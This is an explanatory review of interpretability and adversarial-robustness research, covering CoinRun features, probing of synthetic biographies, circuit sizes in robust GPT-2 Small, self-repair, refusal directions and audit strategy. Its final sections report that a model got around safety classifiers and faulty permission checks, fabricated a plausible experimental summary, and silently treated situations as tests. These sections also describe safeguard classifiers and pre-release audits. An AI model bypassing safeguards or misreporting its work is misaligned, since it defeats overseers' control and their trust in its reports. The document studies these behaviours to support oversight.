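A good agent had to ignore the colours in these experiments, but environments can also vary in ways that an agent must respond to. In the video game CoinRun, which can generate new levels at random, an agent runs and jumps past enemies and spinning saws to reach a coin. An agent trained on a hundred levels can memorise them, but one that must cope with any level has to recognise a saw wherever it appears.

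Experiments with this game led to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network will usually develop interpretable features at some level of abstraction if its training data vary enough at that level, and only if they do. The argument for "only if" is that features people can understand usually generalise to many situations, and training doesn't push a network to learn them if memorising details is enough. The "if" half is weaker, because diversity can't make a network represent something that the task doesn't require.

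The study that proposed it trained a network with five convolutional layers for about two billion time steps. It then used non-negative matrix factorisation to break the third layer's activations down into sums of recurring patterns. Many of the resulting features corresponded to objects such as coins, saws and enemies. The study also traced how each feature affected the agent's estimate of its chance of finishing the level. At one point that estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the agent had mistaken a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

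They also tested whether the agent used these features by editing its weights by hand to blind it to saws. The share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to other causes hardly changed. This is much stronger evidence than a convincing picture. But when the researchers instead made the saws invisible, the agent lost 32% of levels to them, so the edited agent must still have had ways of detecting saws that the analysis had missed.

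To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven collections of levels. Two researchers rated eight features of each agent on whether the feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the agent's estimate made sense. The table shows their average ratings across the two agents for each collection.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
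|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Both columns rise, but not at the same rate. Going from 100 to 1,000 levels improved performance on new levels by 11 percentage points without making the features clearer. Most of the gain in interpretability came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels. The agents trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted, and their features focused on irrelevant objects in the background.

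The ratings were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers were not told how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, because an agent that has memorised its levels gives unusually smooth estimates. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. They called the hypothesis "highly unproven", and all the evidence came from one game.

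Differences between the network's layers offer some further support. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the researchers found the clearest features in the layer that detects objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorised particular colour combinations. Its rules are also few and simple, and the later layers contained mixtures that were hard to decipher.

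Adding visual variety did not make the early layers easier to interpret. The researchers retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork, and separately with noise in the images, and briefly tried adversarial training, but feature visualisation still produced little more than clouds of colour. They suspect that the agent could still solve the game with simple visual shortcuts, so it did not need to learn better visual features. Dai and colleagues did find more structured filters after randomising colours, perhaps because their agents had to find a ball against a constantly changing background.

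The two kinds of variety should therefore have different effects on what an investigator can find. If a factor varies but the right action stays the same, training favours ignoring the factor, so a robot trained under many lighting conditions may have no feature for lighting. If the right action changes with the factor, the network has to represent it, and with enough variety memorisation no longer works as a substitute. An agent trained on many arrangements of saws, for example, needs some way of detecting a saw.

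### Rewording the training text

Both effects can occur together in text, because the wording can change while the fact stays the same. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether varying the wording changes where a language model stores facts. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

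They trained a version of GPT-2 Small on all the biographies, then trained it further to answer questions about half of the people. They tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half, who appeared in its training data only through their biographies.

With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained on every biography 1,350 times, also failed. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

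To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a fact from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Their probes were only nearly linear, because they also allowed a small adjustment to the model's input layer. They placed probes at several points in each biography, starting just after the person's name. The table shows how often the probe at that first point identified the start of the employer's name, and how many questions of all six kinds the model later answered correctly.

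| Biographies of each person | Employer readable after the name | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 2% | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording in five different orders | 97% | 70% |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 99.9% | 96.6% |

Always guessing the most common answer would identify the start of the employer's name 1.5% of the time, so after a single biography the probe found essentially nothing. Just before the employer appeared in the text, the probe found the right answer almost every time. The model had stored the fact but tied it to the wrong cue. When the sentences always come in the same order, the model can predict the employer from everything before it, including the person's birth date, birth city, university and field of study, so the name alone leaves out most of the cue.

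Shuffling the sentences stops the model from doing this, because only the name always comes first. In another version of the data, Allen-Zhu and Li kept some sentences in pairs, so that the birth date always came before the birth city. Probes predicted the city much better once the date had appeared. The model had attached the second fact in each pair partly to the first, as expected if the explanation is right.

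A probe at the name would suggest that the model trained on single biographies had never learned where these people worked, although it could recite the answer from the right starting text. A probe's failure to find a fact is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't learned it, particularly if the fact appeared in only one form during training. Probing is much more reliable when the training data words each fact in different ways.

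Rewording and reordering make a fact easier to find, since a simple tool can now locate it in a predictable place, but they do not disentangle the facts in the strict sense. A linear probe can combine hundreds of neurons, each of which may also carry the person's birthday and university. The probe also detects only what someone has trained it to detect.

Allen-Zhu and Li distinguish this from ordinary augmentation for the same reason. Cropping or masking a picture usually discourages memorisation, whereas rewriting a biography helps a model memorise it in a usable form. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also worked. The model then answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even with only one biography each. Models similar to BERT, which read text in both directions, could not extract most facts no matter how much the biographies were rewritten.

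The benefit can extend to text that nobody has rewritten. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several biographies for only some of the people in the training data, the model also became much better at answering questions about people who had just one biography. Learning to attach facts to some names apparently taught it to do the same for others, so a developer may not need to rewrite every document to make its facts easier to find.

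## Circuit size in adversarially trained language models

A linear probe can find a fact in a language model's activations without showing how the model uses it. To learn how, researchers look for the circuit that is enough to produce a given behaviour. If robustness training simplifies a model's computation, its circuits should be smaller. Elimadi tested this on GPT-2 Small. This appears to be the first comparison of circuit sizes between matched ordinary and adversarially trained language models. The robust model needed a much smaller circuit than the ordinary one to reproduce 90% or more of a behaviour, but not to reproduce 85% or less.

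### How to recover a circuit

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 MLPs, which process the information at each word separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input, so it can affect any of them directly. The model has 32,491 of these direct connections, called edges.

The usual test case is indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to somebody, for example, the missing name is "Mary". According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 Small does this in three steps. One group of attention heads detects that "John" appears twice, a second group makes later heads attend less to "John", and a third, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The model's preference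 for "Mary" is measured by the logit difference, which is the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John".

To measure how many edges this takes, a researcher runs the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one with the names swapped, so that "John" becomes the right answer. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, but restores the *k* most important edges to their values from the original run. If *Y* is the logit difference in favour of "Mary", the faithfulness of those *k* edges is

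$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{corrupted})}{Y(\text{original})-Y(\text{corrupted})}$$

Suppose the model scores "Mary" 4 points higher than "John" on the original prompt and 4 points lower on the corrupted one. If restoring 1,000 edges puts "Mary" 3 points ahead, faithfulness is (3 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 87.5%. A circuit that scores both names equally has a faithfulness of 50%, so 70% is only 20 percentage points above that baseline.

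Percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside their 26-head circuit with its average on similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, which would be a score of about 93% on Elimadi's scale.

Ranking the edges by experiment would take a separate run of the model for each one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a shortcut called edge attribution patching, which estimates every edge's effect from one set of gradients:

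$$\text{score}(e)\approx\big(a_e^{\text{original}}-a_e^{\text{corrupted}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_e}$$

Here $a_e$ is the signal the edge carries. The formula assumes that the model responds linearly between the two prompts. An improved version, EAP-IG, also uses gradients at points in between and finds more faithful circuits. Elimadi used EAP-IG on 200 prompts.

### A robust copy of GPT-2 Small

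Elimadi first tried to train models from scratch, but after 9.9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) the ordinary model chose the right name only 55.4% of the time. For the main experiment, Elimadi therefore took seven copies of the finished GPT-2 Small and trained them further on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. One copy had ordinary training, and the other six were also trained against attacks on the vectors that represent each token. An attack could move a vector by 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average vector's length, and the loss under attack made up 20% or 50% of the total loss. All seven copies still chose the right name 99.4–99.6% of the time.

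A model can seem robust just because an attack is too weak to find its flaws. Elimadi compared one-step and ten-step attacks to check for this, and excluded adversarially trained models whose loss differed by more than 0.1 between the two. Four of the six models passed, and the main comparison uses the most robust of them. The ten-step attack raised that model's loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary copy.

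The robust model's representation was simpler by several measures. An SAE trained on its activations before the eighth block had 2.65% lower reconstruction error than one trained on the ordinary model's. On the name task, 1,196 of its SAE features were active at the words that matter, compared with 1,612 for the ordinary model. Elimadi estimated how much each feature affected the answer. It took 276 features to account for 90% of the total estimated effect in the robust model and 343 in the ordinary one. Those are 23% and 21% of the active features, so the robust model had fewer features to inspect, but its answer didn't depend on a smaller proportion of them.

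The lower SAE error is weak evidence of less superposition, because activations that vary in fewer independent ways are also easier to reconstruct. Elimadi's measurements suggest that the robust model's activations do vary in fewer ways. The variance fell faster from one principal component to the next in the robust model, with an average exponent across layers of 0.99, compared with 0.92. As Elimadi says, this confirms that the simplicity isn't an artefact of the SAEs, but it also offers an explanation for the lower error that doesn't involve superposition.

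SAE error also tracked robustness poorly among the six adversarially trained models. At each attack size, raising the weight of the attacked loss from 20% to 50% made the model more robust but slightly increased the error. The number of active features was more consistent and fell each time.

### How many edges each model needs

For each model, Elimadi recorded the first circuit size that reached each of five levels of faithfulness. To check that the result didn't depend on the training text, Elimadi also trained an ordinary and a robust model on a different collection, FineWeb.

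| Faithfulness | Ordinary | Robust | Ordinary, FineWeb | Robust, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The advantage at high faithfulness appeared in every comparison. All four robust models that passed the attack check needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges to reach 90%, and 2,000 to reach 95%. However, all four were compared with the same ordinary model, so an unusual result for that model would affect all four comparisons. The only other control is the ordinary model in the FineWeb pair. The ordinary model's advantage at 70% is much less certain, because one of the other robust models also needed only 512 edges and the FineWeb pair showed the opposite order.

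The edge counts are coarse. Elimadi tested only 16 circuit sizes, each about twice the one before, so "4,000" means that the model crossed the threshold somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 edges. The ordinary model's circuit could therefore be anywhere from two to eight times as large as the robust model's at 90%, and from four to 16 times as large at 95%. The faithfulness scores behind these counts make the difference look smaller:

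| Edges restored | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With 1,000 edges, the scores were 0.87 and 0.91. The ordinary model then improved so slowly that a gap of a few percentage points became a fourfold difference in edges. The robust model's score also dropped from 0.97 to 0.92 when its circuit grew from 2,000 to 4,000 edges. If we require the score to stay above 0.95 as the circuit grows, the robust model needs 8,000 edges instead of 2,000, and its advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold.

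### Area under the curve

The area under the faithfulness curve doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. Elimadi calculated this area with the number of edges on a logarithmic axis, and the ordinary model scored better, with 0.87 compared to 0.60 for the adversarially trained model.

Circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges take up two thirds of that axis, although none of them reached 75% faithfulness in either model. The ordinary model's lead comes entirely from that region. From 1,000 edges up, the robust model has the larger area (3.35 compared with 3.21).

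The benchmark *MIB* (2025) uses the proportion of edges on a linear axis instead, which gives most of the weight to large circuits. Applying this to Elimadi's published scores puts the robust model slightly ahead, by about 0.96 to 0.94. *MIB* also measures the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends when the aim is to explain everything a model does to produce a behaviour. Neither of Elimadi's curves rises above 1, so this second measure also favours the robust model.

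The ordinary model is therefore slightly better for a rough sketch from a few hundred edges, while the robust model is better for a nearly complete account. Safety work would often require the nearly complete account, since the last few per cent of a behaviour may include the unusual cases. But even the robust model's circuit has at least several hundred edges at 90%, and counting them doesn't show what any of them does, whereas Wang and colleagues could describe the job of each group of heads in a sentence.

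### Other explanations for the smaller circuit

By the definition of faithfulness, restoring almost no edges should give a score near zero. With one, two or four edges restored, however, both models scored about −0.97 on the name task. Elimadi suggests that the ranking admitted harmful edges because it used the absolute size of each edge's score. Alternatively, the calculation may have used a baseline with no preference for either name, in which case a fully corrupted run would score about −1. Correcting for that would raise all the scores, so the same overall pattern would appear at higher thresholds. The ordinary model would need fewer edges at 85% (512 compared with 1,000), the two would tie at 90%, and the robust model would keep a clear advantage only at 95%.

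The ranking method, EAP-IG, could also favour the robust model because it relies on gradients. Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training made gradients a better guide to what an image classifier uses. If it did the same for GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG would select better edges in the robust model, and that model's circuit would look smaller even if the smallest possible circuits in both models were equally large. Someone could test this by measuring the real effect of a sample of edges in both models and comparing it with EAP-IG's estimates.

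The differences in circuit size could also be due to chance, because Elimadi recovered each circuit once, from one set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit discovery on 100 resampled sets of prompts in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using the same family of methods on GPT-2 Small and two larger models. Small changes in the prompts or settings often produced very different circuits. This doesn't refute Elimadi's result, since two circuits can contain different edges and still be the same size, but the sizes need error bars, especially where the two curves are only a few points apart.

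Elimadi also recovered circuits for Greater-Than, a task in which the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt. The score is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to other years, and the robust model scored lower than the ordinary one (0.442, compared with 0.671). The robust model needed 2,000 edges to reach 95% faithfulness and the ordinary model needed 8,000, but both passed 90% with only 256. Elimadi rightly doesn't count this as a test of the main claim, because the robust model's weaker ability at the task could explain its smaller circuit. The evidence for that claim therefore comes from one task, one small model and one kind of attack.

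### Self-repair

A small, faithful circuit can still leave out components that matter. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally move the name to the output started doing so. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these backup heads. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

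Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output, to see what changes. Self-repair makes the results misleading. Suppose head A supplies the right name, and head B does so only if A is missing. Removing either head alone changes little, so both seem unimportant, but removing both destroys the behaviour.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this in the same circuit. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by just 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects added together. Their method finds backups by removing a known set of components *S* and checking which other components become more important:

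$$\text{growth}(u)=\text{effect of removing }u\text{ after }S-\text{effect of removing }u\text{ alone}$$

An irrelevant head has little effect either way, while a backup's effect grows. This ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method using only the intact model did so 67% of the time.

Wang and colleagues proposed a test, called completeness, for components missing from a circuit. The test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checks whether the two still behave alike. The circuit had matched the intact model well, and it still matched after most removals. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the logit differences of the circuit and the model diverge by as much as 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

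Adversarial training could plausibly add backups for a model's main heads. Elimadi's faithfulness test leaves the main heads working, so backups may stay inactive and be left out of the circuit. A robust model could therefore have a small circuit and many backups that the test misses. Elimadi also applied the method of Gong and colleagues, but the resulting circuits had only 10–14 components and were far below 85% faithfulness in both models, so we can't tell from them whether the robust model's smaller circuits at 90% and 95% faithfulness are also more complete.

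### Self-repair without dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backups, as one would expect from Marshall and Kirchner's coding argument. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output from other prompts.

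When they did this to attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score that the model's top answer had lost. Part of this recovery came from later attention layers that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score and now lowered it less.

Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it might still increase it. Comparing models that differ only in dropout would test this. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes suitable models, trained with dropout rates of 0%, 10% and 30%. It also notes that the developers of recent open models such as LLaMA don't report using dropout, so self-repair in those models probably has another cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would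 favor backups in the same way that dropout does.

Some self-repair involves no backup at all. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from models of several families and sizes, and attribute possibly 30% of the repair to normalisation. Before producing its scores, a model divides its running total by a number *S* proportional to the total's length. Removing a head usually shortens the total, so the division leaves everything else larger. If *S′* is the new number, the score of the right answer changes by

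$$\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\times\text{original score}+\frac{S}{S'}\times\text{change in the head's contribution}$$

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and *S* is 2% larger than *S′*. The score then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its behavior. An investigator who attributed the smaller drop to a backup component would search for one that doesn't exist. Rushing and Nanda also found that the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original damage.

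Larger models may compensate less for removed attention heads on the name task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed name-copying heads from six models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. The other components made up for the whole loss in the smallest model, but in the largest, 0.38 of the 0.5 loss remained.

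Part of the reason is that the smallest model has heads that normally lower the score of the correct name. They lower it less after ablation, which offsets the damage. In the largest model, these heads have much less effect to begin with. Ablation should therefore be less misleading in larger models, at least on this task.

The largest model still had active backups. When Gupta and colleagues stopped selected heads from adjusting after a slightly larger loss, the damage grew by about 0.30. It took 34 heads to account for most of the helpful response in the largest model, but only one in the billion-parameter model. The overall repair may have been small because other heads' changes partly cancelled the helpful ones. Finding a complete circuit would then require finding more backups in the larger model, even though it recovers less.

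### How refusal changes in larger models

Research on robustness training in larger language models has mostly examined representations rather than circuit size. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model represents its refusal of harmful requests. It compared three versions of Llama 2 7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The first was the original, which already had safety training. The second had further training against attacks on the vectors that represent its input tokens, as in Elimadi's experiment. The third had latent adversarial training, which attacks activations inside the network, here at the fourth layer.

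For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, Abbas and colleagues subtracted the model's activations on one request from its activations on the other. They then found the directions that accounted for most of the variation in these differences.

| Version | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% |
| Attacks on token vectors | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% |

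Two directions captured about 74% of the variation after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original model. Abbas and colleagues had expected that disturbing the activations would instead spread refusal over more directions. Training against attacks on the token vectors did spread it slightly. The effect on refusal may therefore depend on where in the network the attack takes place.

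A representation with two main directions is easier to summarise than one with many, but the directions may not have a clear meaning. The harmful requests included one for a script to exploit software, and the harmless ones included one for tips on staying healthy. These differ in subject as well as in harmfulness, so the second direction might have little to do with refusal. Abbas and colleagues say they are unsure what the directions mean. Latent adversarial training made the differences between requests more concentrated, but harmful and harmless requests appeared less clearly separated in plots of the activations' own two main directions.

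The original model is also an imperfect control because it had no extra training without attacks. Parts of the training other than the attacks can change how a model represents refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the concentration of refusal in a few directions in a small model to training examples whose refusals begin the same way. More varied openings could spread refusal over more directions. A fair test of latent adversarial training would therefore use the same refusal texts for every version of the model.

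The training objective also affects how models implement refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, taught refusal to three models with 8–9 billion parameters by imitation, by imitation with written reasoning, and by comparing good and bad answers. None of these methods is adversarial training, but each produced a different refusal direction in every model. The components responsible also changed. In Llama 3.1, an attention head had the largest effect after plain imitation, while an MLP in the last layer did after training with reasoning. The study did not measure how many edges a faithful circuit needs, so it doesn't test Elimadi's result in these larger models.

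## What a trade-off would mean for safety strategies

A developer who wants a model to be both hard to attack and easy to inspect needs to know whether one goal gets in the way of the other. A real trade-off exists if, at equal task performance and training cost, more robustness forces a worse score on a stated measure of interpretability. The best score available at robustness *r* is

$$I^*(r)=\max\{\,I(M)\;:\;R(M)=r,\;\;P(M)\ge p,\;\;C(M)\le c\,\}$$

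Here *M* is any model that someone could train, *I* is its interpretability score, *R* its robustness, *P* its task performance and *C* its training cost. There is a trade-off wherever the best interpretability score falls as *r* rises. Where the best score rises instead, the two goals support each other. Each measure of interpretability has its own curve, so testing the claim that robustness makes networks harder to interpret requires specifying a measure.

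### Why a correlation is not enough

The definition concerns the best model that anyone could train, but an experiment compares only the few that someone did train. Suppose three classifiers cost the same to train:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Neurons that people can name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| Robust, first method | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Robust, second method | 80% | 50% | 60% |

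In the first two rows, robustness and nameable neurons are negatively correlated, but the third row has the same robustness with no loss of nameable neurons. A developer therefore does not have to choose between them at that level of robustness. One model that keeps its nameable neurons is enough to rule out a trade-off there, however many others lose theirs, because those can only make a trade-off more plausible.

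Lost abilities can also distort the comparison, because a network that does less may look easier to interpret. Elimadi's copies of GPT-2 Small got worse at Greater-Than, the task of giving a later year, as they became more robust. Their scores fell almost steadily, from 0.671 for the ordinary copy to 0.442 for the most robust one. Researchers need to compare the robust model with an ordinary model that is equally bad at the task to separate that loss from a change in interpretability. Zhang and Zhu used an underfitted network as this kind of control.

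Training computation is harder to equalise. Elimadi's ordinary and robust copies saw the same text, but each ten-step attack takes ten extra runs forwards and backwards through the model, so the robust copies needed several times as much computation. An ordinary model trained with that much computation might have been better. Using attacks that need less computation doesn't necessarily help, because they can produce a model that only appears robust. When Elimadi tried to train a model from scratch against a one-step attack, the model's loss was 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under the ten-step version.

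### If the two goals support each other

If more robust models are also easier to interpret, a developer should do robustness training first and then audit the model for dangerous behaviour before release. Auditing first would waste effort, because robustness training changes the features the auditors studied.

A broader argument for this plan is that people may never fully understand a network that hasn't been hardened. Its starting point is that methods for improving either robustness or interpretability often improve both. Training a classifier to have more focused saliency maps tends to make it more robust, and adversarial training tends to make its saliency maps and feature visualisations clearer.

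The argument also draws on an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learned to classify photographs from patterns that people can't see. Theoretical work offers some further support. Very wide networks behave approximately like simpler models called kernel machines, and an analysis of those models finds useful but uninterpretable features in the data itself, independent of any particular network. If real networks rely on such features, no amount of effort will explain those features in terms that people find intuitive, and it would be better to train networks not to use them than to keep trying to name them.

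Hardening and inspection could also complement each other. A network may have substantial machinery for producing its worst failures, yet produce them only on inputs that testers are unlikely to find. Adversarial training depends on finding those inputs, so it could miss failures that researchers might catch by inspecting the network for the machinery.

One objection is that robustness and interpretability might have a common cause. Many training methods discourage needless complexity, which could make a network both more robust and easier to interpret. A developer might then get interpretable features more easily from a method other than adversarial training. Comparing adversarially trained networks with equally accurate networks regularised in other ways would help show whether training on attacks itself affects interpretability.

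The argument also assumes that the uninterpretable features are useful, so removing them lowers performance, as it did for the robust ResNet-50, which lost 20 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. If this is typical, robustness and interpretability support each other only among less capable models. The plan could still be right for a developer who is willing to give up some capability for safety, but competitors who aren't willing will have the more capable model.

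Superposition raises a further doubt. If adversarial examples come from interference between features, the features might still be recognisable, and people would need better tools for separating them rather than a network with fewer of them. Defenders of the argument reply that deep, narrow networks have proved more robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size. They argue that superposition should have made the narrow networks less robust, because a narrow layer has to carry more information per neuron. Critics answer that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. Width is only an indirect measure of superposition, so this comparison can't show which side is right.

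The most important limit of adversarial training for safety is that it acts only on the failures its attacks find. Suppose a model behaves badly when a prompt contains a particular phrase. If no attack produces anything like that phrase, training will not target the behaviour, and the developer may become more confident in a model that is no safer. Auditors of a model trained this way should therefore spend most of their time on behaviours the attacks were unlikely to trigger.

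### If they conflict

If robustness training makes a model harder to interpret, the developer could audit a version of the same model trained with little or none of it. This assumes that what auditors learn about that version also holds for the deployed model.

Suppose auditors can find a share *d* of the dangerous mechanisms in the sibling, and a share *s* of the dangerous mechanisms in the released, hardened model also exist in the sibling. If auditors are equally good at finding the shared mechanisms and the others, auditing the sibling will uncover a share *sd* of the released model's dangerous mechanisms. With *d* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.7, this is 63%. Auditing the sibling would be worthwhile if auditors could find only half of these mechanisms by studying the released model directly, but not if they could find 70%.

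The weakness of this plan is that nobody knows *s*. Hardening might create a mechanism that the sibling never had, which studying the sibling would not reveal. Matching the two models feature by feature is also difficult. As Elimadi points out, when two models have separately trained SAEs, an entry in one dictionary has no corresponding entry in the other. Even two SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different dictionaries. A more practical check is to use findings from the sibling to predict how the hardened model will behave on new prompts or when a particular component is removed. If the predictions fail, the audit of the sibling doesn't apply to the hardened model.

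The developer could instead put the protection outside the model and leave its weights unchanged. Anthropic does this to prevent misuse. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. An audit of the model's internals therefore covers both products.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes safeguard classifiers that monitor each conversation and can either end it or pass it to a less capable model. This assumes that the classifiers will recognise any attack that would succeed against the main model. If they miss one, the main model is as vulnerable as before. Making them more sensitive means blocking more harmless requests, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some.

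Passing a conversation to another model also enlarges the system that needs auditing. Anthropic tested such handoffs in about 720 simulated investigations per model and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, because the conversation continued with a less aligned model. Outside protection also depends on the main model not working around it. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to complete a user's task. Such problems occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

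A third possibility is to harden the model less, which makes sense if mild training provides most of the protection. In Elimadi's experiment, a model trained on attacks half as large as those used for the most robust model gained about 90% as much protection against the ten-step attack and lost half as much of its ability at Greater-Than. On the name task, it needed no more edges than the most robust model to reach 90% or 95% faithfulness.

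The developer could also limit which parts of the model to protect, but an attacker can exploit the unprotected parts. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses the components most relevant to adversarial behaviour to reduce the computation that attacks require during training. It reports that protecting only the last token at the last layer was ineffective, but that robustness improved substantially when the defence covered more tokens at the end of the text and acted earlier in the network.

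If the main danger is misuse by outsiders, external protection is the natural starting point, because developers can strengthen it without auditing the model's internals again. If the main danger is that the model itself has harmful aims, limited hardening is a better choice than auditing a sibling model, because auditors can still study the model that people will use.

### If the answer varies

The evidence from real networks fits neither case neatly. Adversarial training can add features on easy tasks and remove them on hard ones, and the diversity hypothesis suggests that varied training makes features clearer only at the level where the variety occurs. A developer can't predict from these results how hardening will affect a new model's interpretability, so the sensible policy is to measure it before and after.

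The "before" version should have the same amount of extra training as the hardened one, but without the attacks. In Elimadi's experiment, extra training on ordinary text alone reduced GPT-2 Small's Greater-Than score from 0.706 to 0.671. The most robust model scored 0.442. Someone who compared it with the original model would attribute the whole drop to the attacks, although about 13% of it occurred with extra training alone.

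The measure should also match the job that the auditors have to do. Suppose an auditor needs one minute to examine each edge of a circuit. Elimadi's edge counts for the name task then give these working times:

| Faithfulness required | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges, 9 hours | 1,000 edges, 17 hours |
| 85% | 1,000 edges, 17 hours | 1,000 edges, 17 hours |
| 90% | 4,000 edges, 67 hours | 1,000 edges, 17 hours |
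| 95% | 16,000 edges, 267 hours | 2,000 edges, 33 hours |

Hardening saves the auditor 234 hours at 95% faithfulness but adds eight hours at 70%. Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit, because it doesn't reproduce the behaviour well enough, but a less faithful description might still help an auditor decide which behaviours to examine more closely.

Suppose the auditor sketches 100 behaviours at 70% faithfulness, then extends the suspicious ones to 95%. The sketches take 853 hours for the ordinary model and 1,667 for the robust one. Each extension takes 258 hours for the ordinary model but only 17 for the robust one. Robustness training would therefore slow down the audit if three or fewer behaviours need extending, and speed it up if four or more do.

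The result also depends on the assumption that each edge takes one minute to understand. If edges in the robust model took more than eight times as long, its advantage at 95% would disappear. Counting edges doesn't measure this, so a developer should also time people working on both versions.

### Interpretability in audits before release

Some developers already look inside their models before releasing them. *White-Box Interpretability* describes how Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview using an SAE whose features included "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". The results can affect decisions about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's alignment assessment makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely.

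*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that gives auditors sentences instead of a list of features. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where Claude treated a situation as a test without saying so.

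Anthropic used natural language autoencoders again for Mythos 5.1. In one coding session, the model couldn't run programs but claimed that one of two game strategies had won in its tests. The autoencoder described that passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". Automated investigators looked for such mismatches in conversations that monitoring had flagged, and people reviewed the patterns the investigators found. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern.

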